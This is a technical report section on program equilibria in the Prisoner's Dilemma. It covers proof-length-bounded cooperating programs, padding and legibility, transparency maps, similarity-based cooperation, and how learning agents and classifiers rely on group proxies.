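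Step 1 depends on how much longer a proof becomes when the system verifies it. Critch and colleagues assume that the length grows in proportion to the original. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their system, a polynomial of degree 16. The weaker bound is enough because the only proofs verified in the argument are tiny compared with k.

### Padded programs

A limit on proof length also penalises opponents for the length of their code. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and the statement "Y cooperates with DUPOC(k)" has to specify Y's code. If that takes more than k symbols, no proof of the statement fits within the limit, and DUPOC(k) defects whatever Y does.

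Suppose k is 100,000, which is enough for a proof that CooperateBot cooperates. If we add a comment of a million random characters to CooperateBot, it still cooperates with everyone, but DUPOC(k) cannot prove it and defects. DUPOC(k) then gets 3 instead of 2, and the padded program gets −1 instead of 2. If we pad a copy of DUPOC(k) instead, the original and the copy both fail to find a proof of cooperation, so both defect and get 0. An abbreviation could shorten a million repeated spaces, but most random padding has no short description, because there are far more texts of a million characters than descriptions of 100,000 symbols.

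Padding has the opposite effect on CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. A padded DefectBot gets 3 from CUPOD(k), while an unpadded one gets 0 if k is large enough. So whether illegible code hurts or helps its author depends on what the other program does by default.

Critch allows for long opponents by letting the limit on proof length grow with the length of the opponent's code. He calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols that its opponent cooperates, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code and G is an increasing function. If G grows fast enough and the proof system meets some efficiency conditions, any two G-fair programs cooperate once their values of k are large enough.

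This removes the penalty for length but not the penalty for being hard to analyse, as a short program shows. Let H ignore its opponent and do the following:

```
H(Y):
    run DUPOC(k) on the code of H
    if the result is C:
        return D
    otherwise:
        return C
```

If DUPOC(k) cooperated with H, it would have a proof that H cooperates, but H would defect. Since the system proves only true statements, DUPOC(k) must defect. H therefore cooperates with every opponent, as CooperateBot does, yet DUPOC(k) still defects against it. H's code has a fixed length apart from the digits of k. PA can prove that H cooperates by checking every possible proof of up to k symbols, but that proof is too long for DUPOC(k) to find. The construction also works against a G-fair version of DUPOC if an algorithm can compute its limit. This is a concrete case of the consequence of Rice's theorem, since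 any such program halts on every input and is not constant.

Critch and colleagues regard the demand for legibility as a virtue. DUPOC does not reward opponents made of "spaghetti code", so it gives authors a reason to write programs that others can verify. Critch and colleagues leave open the conditions under which a population containing DUPOC would evolve until every program rewards legible cooperation. The argument for demanding legibility is persuasive when the code is padded, because its author can delete the padding, but weaker when the program is a large neural network, which may have no legible version.

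Legibility also depends on the verifier. A proof about a program in an unfamiliar language may first have to describe how that language works. This adds a fixed number of symbols to the proof, which matters little when k is very large but can determine the outcome when k is small.

The order of the search can matter too. DUPOC(k) tries every string in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues note that two copies would cooperate within a fraction of a second if they tried the known proof of their mutual cooperation first. They add that faster verification may require the programs to follow more similar standards. If a program had a time limit instead of a length limit, it could recognise an opponent only if it reached the relevant proof in time, so the search order would work much like a list of approved partners.

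### CupodTrollBot and the length of consistency proofs

CupodTrollBot is designed to discriminate by text and defects only against CUPOD(k). It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent is exactly CUPOD(k), and defects if it finds one. Against DUPOC(k) that statement is false, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates for every k.

DUPOC(k) cooperates only if it can prove within k symbols that its opponent cooperates. Here, that requires proving that another search with the same limit fails. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that k symbols are not always enough for such a proof. AntiBot searches up to k symbols for a proof that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate, and the system would have proved a falsehood. The search therefore fails and AntiBot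 defects, so the statement that it defects against its copy is true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer.

Whether they are enough for CupodTrollBot depends on an open question in logic. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. The system can prove Con(n) for each particular n by checking finitely many candidates. Friedman and Pudlák showed that the shortest such proof has at least n^ε symbols for some ε greater than 0. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether a proof of about n symbols exists. They call this the bounded consistency problem.

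The two questions are connected because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. If the system could prove a contradiction in slightly fewer than k symbols, a few more lines would prove the false statement that DUPOC(k) is CUPOD(k). CupodTrollBot would find that proof and defect. A proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates with DUPOC(k) therefore rules out any such contradiction. If DUPOC(k) can find such a proof within its limit, the system proves Con(n), for an n slightly below k, in slightly more than k symbols.

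For large k, both programs therefore cooperate and get 2 if the proof fits. If it does not, DUPOC(k) defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1.

The uncertainty disappears if CupodTrollBot compares its opponent's text directly with CUPOD(k), as CliqueBot compares texts, instead of searching for a proof. This version would take the same action as the original against every opponent. But a proof that two particular texts differ is short, so DUPOC(k) would cooperate with the new version once k is large enough. If the proof about the original exceeds DUPOC(k)'s length limit, DUPOC(k) treats the two versions differently because the same test is written in two ways.

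The problem also arises for programs that do not test text. Duclaux and colleagues examined twelve programs and settled 69 of the 78 pairings, including each program's pairing with its own copy. The other nine depend on questions of this kind. One of them pairs DUPOC(k) with DBot, which runs its opponent against DefectBot and returns the opposite action. DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DUPOC(k). To cooperate in return, DUPOC(k) would have to prove that its own search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails.

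Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which a program spreads when it earns more than average. They used eight programs, including DUPOC and DBot, and 1,000 random starting mixtures. Under the assumption that the proofs in question do not fit, all 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. Under the assumption that they do fit, 959 did, and the other 41 were still at full defection when the simulation ended. The open question therefore affects individual matches more than the overall result, at least for these eight programs.

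A limit on proof length affects PrudentBot more. A version with a limit of k symbols on both tests has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. If the opponent is DUPOC(k) or another copy of this PrudentBot, that again means proving that a search of up to k symbols fails. Both matches end in mutual cooperation if the proof fits within k symbols, and in mutual defection otherwise. The idealised PrudentBot avoids this difficulty by running its second test in PA+1. A bounded program can only raise the limit on its second test, and the same difficulty would arise with an opponent whose own search runs up to the higher limit.

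## Hiding the opponent's identity

The conditions so far restrict how a program may respond to the code it reads. A designer can instead restrict what the program reads. A program that never sees its opponent's text, name or markers cannot check them against a list. But the opponent's code also shows how the opponent will act, and a program with no information about its opponent's conduct cannot reward that conduct.

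### Transparency maps

Duclaux and colleagues study this with a finite set of admissible programs that both players know. Each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code, and chooses its action based on that belief. The belief gives each admissible program a probability of being the opponent. A transparency map τ assigns a belief to each possible opponent. If the players submit X and Y, X acts on τ(Y) and Y acts on τ(X).

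At one extreme, τ(Y) gives Y probability 1, and the game is the ordinary program game with open code. At the other extreme, τ is constant, so a program receives the same belief whoever its opponent is. It therefore takes the same action in every match, and choosing a program amounts to choosing C or D. Two DefectBots form an equilibrium under every map, because neither reacts to the belief it receives.

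Some maps reveal a program's behaviour but not its text. One such map groups programs that take the same actions against every admissible program when the code is open, and τ(Y) assigns equal probability to each member of Y's group. A program given this belief knows how its opponent acts in every open-code match, but not which member of the group it is facing.

Duclaux and colleagues do not examine this map, but their table of outcomes for twelve programs shows its effect. DUPOC and CIMCIC have different texts but take the same action against all twelve, assuming the disputed proofs about failed searches do not fit within the length limit. Another of the twelve, DupocTrollBot, defects against the exact text of DUPOC and cooperates with every other program. With open code, DUPOC and CIMCIC both defect against DupocTrollBot, yet DUPOC gets 0 and CIMCIC gets 3. Under the behaviour-only map,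 DupocTrollBot receives the same belief in both matches, with probability one half on DUPOC and one half on CIMCIC, so it must treat them alike.

The map makes every program give equal treatment to opponents that behave alike, whatever rule the program's author wrote. Like the equal-treatment condition, it still lets a program favour some opponents over others based on any difference in their behaviour.

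Another problem is that the lists record how programs act when they can read each other's code. Under the map, programs act on beliefs and may behave differently. Any record of behaviour has this weakness because it covers only the situations tested, so a player can change what its program does in all other situations without changing the record.

### Undetectable deviations

Duclaux and colleagues turn this weakness into a general condition. Player 1 has undetectable deviations if, for every program X it might submit, every belief μ its program might receive and every action a, there is a program X′ such that

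- player 2's program receives the same belief about X′ as about X, and
- X′ takes action a when it receives μ.

If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. The theorem covers equilibria in which each player submits a single program instead of choosing at random among several. The proof compares one switch of program with one switch of action:

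1. Suppose X and Y form a program equilibrium in which X plays a and Y plays b. X acts on the belief μ = τ(Y).
2. Let a* be player 1's best reply to b in the original game. By assumption, some program X′ looks the same as X to player 2's program and plays a* on receiving μ.
3. If player 1 switches to X′, Y receives the same belief as before and still plays b. The switch therefore changes only player 1's own action, from a to a*.
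4. In an equilibrium no switch is profitable, so a must already be a best reply to b.
5. The same argument applies to player 2, so (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, any such equilibrium is also a program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that always plays the required action.

Complete blinding uses a constant map, which gives a program the same input for every opponent. This prevents the program from treating two opponents differently, but it also removes every equilibrium with cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either player can replace any program with DefectBot without changing the other program's input, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome left.

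The theorem also covers maps that reveal a program's identity but not how it behaves, such as a map that shows only a colour that any program can have. As with marker strings, a player could submit a DefectBot of the favoured colour, so a label can support cooperation only if it limits what the program carrying it can do.

The theorem applies only if each group of programs that look the same to an opponent includes at least one program for each action. With eight programs and two actions, this means a map can produce at most four different beliefs. If a map gives each program its own belief, every deviation is detectable, but cooperation may still fail, depending on how the programs use their beliefs.

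### How much information cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues tested intermediate maps on the eight programs from their population simulations: CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot, DBot, OBot, EBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. EBot defects against opponents that cooperate with DefectBot. It cooperates with the others if they cooperate with CooperateBot or MirrorBot.

These programs decide by a threshold rule. For each candidate in its belief, a program works out what it would do if it knew it faced that candidate. It then adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least α, its caution level. Under this rule DUPOC can be exploited, because its actual opponent may be one it would have defected against if it had known the opponent's identity.

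In these beliefs, the actual opponent has the highest probability, and the probability of other candidate programs falls exponentially with their distance from it. One family of maps measures distance by behaviour, counting the opponents against which two programs act differently. The other measures it by syntax, counting the edits that turn one program's code tree into the other's and dividing by the size of the larger tree.

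Suppose that DUPOC holds such beliefs and that each difference in behaviour halves a candidate's probability. Calculating from the published outcomes, DUPOC assigns a total probability of 0.72 to programs with which it would cooperate when it faces TitForTatBot, 0.69 when it faces CooperateBot and 0.64 when it faces another DUPOC. At a caution level of 0.6, it cooperates with all three. At 0.7 it cooperates only with TitForTatBot, although it would cooperate with any of the three if it knew which one it faced. Another DUPOC scores lowest because it behaves much like OBot and CUPOD, against which DUPOC defects. Partial blinding has therefore introduced a new kind of unequal treatment, in which a program is treated worse because of what similar programs do.

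To compare the two families, the researchers defined a transparency level t, the average share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that one random draw from the belief removes. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits, so at t = 0.48 a draw removes about 1.44 bits on average. They varied t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For each value, they computed all the equilibria, including those in which players choose their programs at random, and reran their population simulations, which use a model called replicator dynamics.

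At each caution level from 0.5 upward, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at a critical transparency level and remained at every higher level:

| Caution level | Critical level, behavioural maps | Critical level, syntactic maps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The simulations switched at the same points. With behavioural maps and a caution level of 0.8, for example, every population ended in mutual defection at t = 0.47 and in full cooperation at t = 0.48. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium throughout, but no population settled there once full cooperation was possible. At the same caution level, a partly cooperative equilibrium, in which both players cooperate with probability 11/18, appeared at t = 0.71.

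Cooperation required less transparency with syntactic maps than with behavioural maps at caution levels up to 0.7, but more at 0.8 and 0.9.

In the behavioural family, the pattern did not hold in three narrow ranges of low transparency: t = 0.03 for a caution level of 0.7, t = 0.13 to 0.15 for 0.8, and t = 0.34 to 0.37 for 0.9. These ranges had two further equilibria, with mutual cooperation at probabilities of 1/6 and 1/3, but the populations reached neither and instead cycled among CUPOD, DUPOC, EBot and TitForTatBot. Mutual cooperation averaged about 0.2 over time.

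All these figures assume that the disputed proofs exceed the length limit. If they fit, high transparency still brings full cooperation, but there is no longer a single critical level. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency. Whether more transparency generally enlarges the set of equilibrium outcomes is an open question.

The sharp thresholds also depend on the decision rule. At any t above 0, the belief gives the actual opponent the highest probability, and no two of the eight programs share a belief. A program that acted only on the most likely candidate would therefore play as if the code were open. Below the critical levels, the programs have enough information to identify their opponent but defect because they weigh all the candidates together. None of the eight programs compares texts, so the experiment measures how much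 a map reduces cooperation but not how much text-based discrimination it prevents.

### Programs that see only how alike they are

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives programs even less information. Each program receives a single number that measures how different the two submitted programs are. This number depends on both programs, whereas a transparency map depends only on the opponent.

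Their simplest example uses a Prisoner's Dilemma equivalent to the one in this report. Each player submits a threshold θ, and its program cooperates if the difference it observes is at most θ. The observed difference is |θ₁ − θ₂| plus noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, separately for each player. If both submit a threshold of 1, both always cooperate and each gets 2.

Suppose one player lowers its threshold from 1 to 1 − δ, where δ is at most one half. This has two effects:

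- Its own probability of cooperating falls by 2δ, because the threshold is lower and the observed difference is larger. Cooperating costs 1, so the player saves 2δ.
- The opponent's probability of cooperating falls by δ, because the opponent also observes a larger difference. The opponent's cooperation is worth 3, so the player loses 3δ.

The net loss is δ, and no other threshold does better, so it is an equilibrium for both players to set a threshold of 1. Any common threshold strictly between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, with less cooperation. At 0.4, for example, each player cooperates 40% of the time and gets 0.8. In the remaining equilibria, both thresholds are 0 or below and both players always defect.

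The form of the noise also matters. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve and cooperating gives the other player only 2 units for each unit the cooperator gives up. The players still choose equal thresholds in equilibrium, but neither cooperates more than half the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. For any outcome that gives each player at least the minimax value, there is a difference measure under which that outcome is an equilibrium. The measure needs only two values, 0 if both players submit the agreed programs and 1 otherwise. The programs play the target outcome when they receive 0 and punish when they receive 1. They never see each other's text, but the measure lets them discriminate as if they had checked each other against an approved list. Such a measure can also support unequal outcomes, by returning 0 for two different programs and 1 for two copies of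 the same program.

To exclude such measures, the researchers require that the measure treat the two players symmetrically and that no program appear more similar to a given program than its own copy does. A player must also be able to appear as different as possible from its opponent while playing any strategy. Under these conditions, in a symmetric game where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two players' actions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. The rough reason is that a player who earned less than its opponent could do better by submitting a copy of the opponent's program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players must therefore cooperate with the same probability in the best equilibrium.

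A program that sees only this number cannot favour opponents on a list or check how an opponent treats third parties. It treats any two opponents alike if they appear equally different from it. But it rewards similarity itself, even when a dissimilar opponent is willing to cooperate. If a player with a threshold of 3 meets a player with a threshold of 1, both observe a difference between 2 and 3. The first always cooperates and gets −1, while the second always defects and gets 3. The first player is more willing to cooperate, and the second defects only because their thresholds are far apart. The rule resembles CliqueBot's but uses a gradual measure of similarity instead of an exact match.

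To test whether learning systems could find such equilibria, Oesterheld and colleagues trained neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating is itself hard to learn. Full mutual cooperation gave each player −1, and full mutual defection gave each −5. The two networks took turns improving their play against each other. The 26 runs from random starting points generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Defection is the best reply to an opponent that does not already reward similarity, so neither network could raise its payoff by starting to cooperate.

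The researchers then added a preliminary stage, in which each network learned to do well against both its own copy and randomly generated opponents. The networks cooperated almost fully by the end of this stage but lost some of that cooperation when they trained against each other, and 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, and the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average. The researchers warn that learning to tell copies from random opponents may not prepare a network for a skilled opponent that does not cooperate.

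### Proxies

Hiding an opponent's identity does not help if something visible correlates with it. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) shows how learning agents come to rely on such a proxy. In the paper's game, six players repeatedly chose partners and crossed a river in two-seat boats to reach apples. A player could paddle, which worked well only if the partner paddled too, or flail, which was slow and penalised a paddling partner. The game is a Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates.

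Every player was purple or teal and wore a badge that identified it throughout an episode. The learning agents trained among twenty players with fixed habits, half of them cooperators. Colour was unrelated to conduct in some training communities and predicted it perfectly in others. The researchers then tested the agents in groups where colour and conduct were unrelated.

They scored each agent by how far its choice of partners followed colour instead of conduct. An agent that chose only by colour would score about 28 to 48, one that chose at random about −10 to 10, and one that chose only by conduct about −48 to −28. The table gives average scores in the last race:

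| | After 2 races | After 8 races |
|---|---|---|
| Agents without memory | 21.4 | 13.2 |
| Agents with memory | 14.1 | 4.6 |

Memory and longer episodes reduced reliance on colour, but even agents with both did not reliably choose cooperators. Reliance on colour grew roughly in proportion to how well colour had predicted behaviour in training. The theoretical model had implied a sudden jump instead, because a perfectly rational agent would fully exploit any correlation it could detect. The agents were small networks trained only on this game, so their scores can't be used to predict how later systems will behave.

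The badges complicate the case for blinding. A badge predicts nothing by itself, but it lets a player remember who paddled. Hiding the badges while leaving the colours visible would have removed the best means of judging individuals by their conduct and left players with colour as a proxy.

Zhu (2025), in *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, finds a similar problem with removing group identity from training data. He considers a decision maker who uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each applicant is qualified. If the model is not given an applicant's group, its estimate for a given set of features is an average over the groups, weighted by how common each group is among people with those features. When some features are proxies for the group, the weights vary with the features, and the estimate may still rank applicants by group.

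A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another are qualified, and that two thirds of qualified people pass a test but only one third of unqualified people do. There are two neighbourhoods of equal size. The first group makes up 90% of the first neighbourhood and 10% of the second. A model that sees only the test result and the neighbourhood estimates these chances of being qualified:

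| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| First neighbourhood | 85% | 59% |
| Second neighbourhood | 41% | 15% |

With a cutoff of 50%, the decision maker accepts applicants from the first neighbourhood who failed the test and rejects applicants from the second who passed it. Yet once an applicant's group is known, the neighbourhood adds no information about whether they are qualified.

Zhu proposes an alternative he calls common identity. The model trains on data that include applicants' groups, then makes an estimate for each applicant as if they belonged to each group in turn. The decision maker must average these estimates using the same fixed weights for every applicant. With equal weights, everyone in the example who passed the test scores 61% and everyone who failed scores 39%, in both neighbourhoods, so the same 50% cutoff now accepts exactly those who passed.

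In Zhu's basic model, people decide whether to become qualified, and low expectations of a group can be self-fulfilling because they discourage its members from doing so. A rule that requires equal acceptance rates does not always break this cycle. Under common identity, both groups face the same standard in every equilibrium, and these equilibria remain even after a regulator lifts the rule. The regulator must be able to inspect the estimates, which is possible for a trained model but not for a human judge's private opinion.

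Blinding the data can therefore make discrimination harder to correct, because it leaves the proxies in place and removes the information that this remedy needs. The designer of a program game would face the same problem if they hid the programs' names but left the coding style visible. Programs could use style as a proxy for authorship, and the designer could detect this only by keeping a record of who wrote each program.
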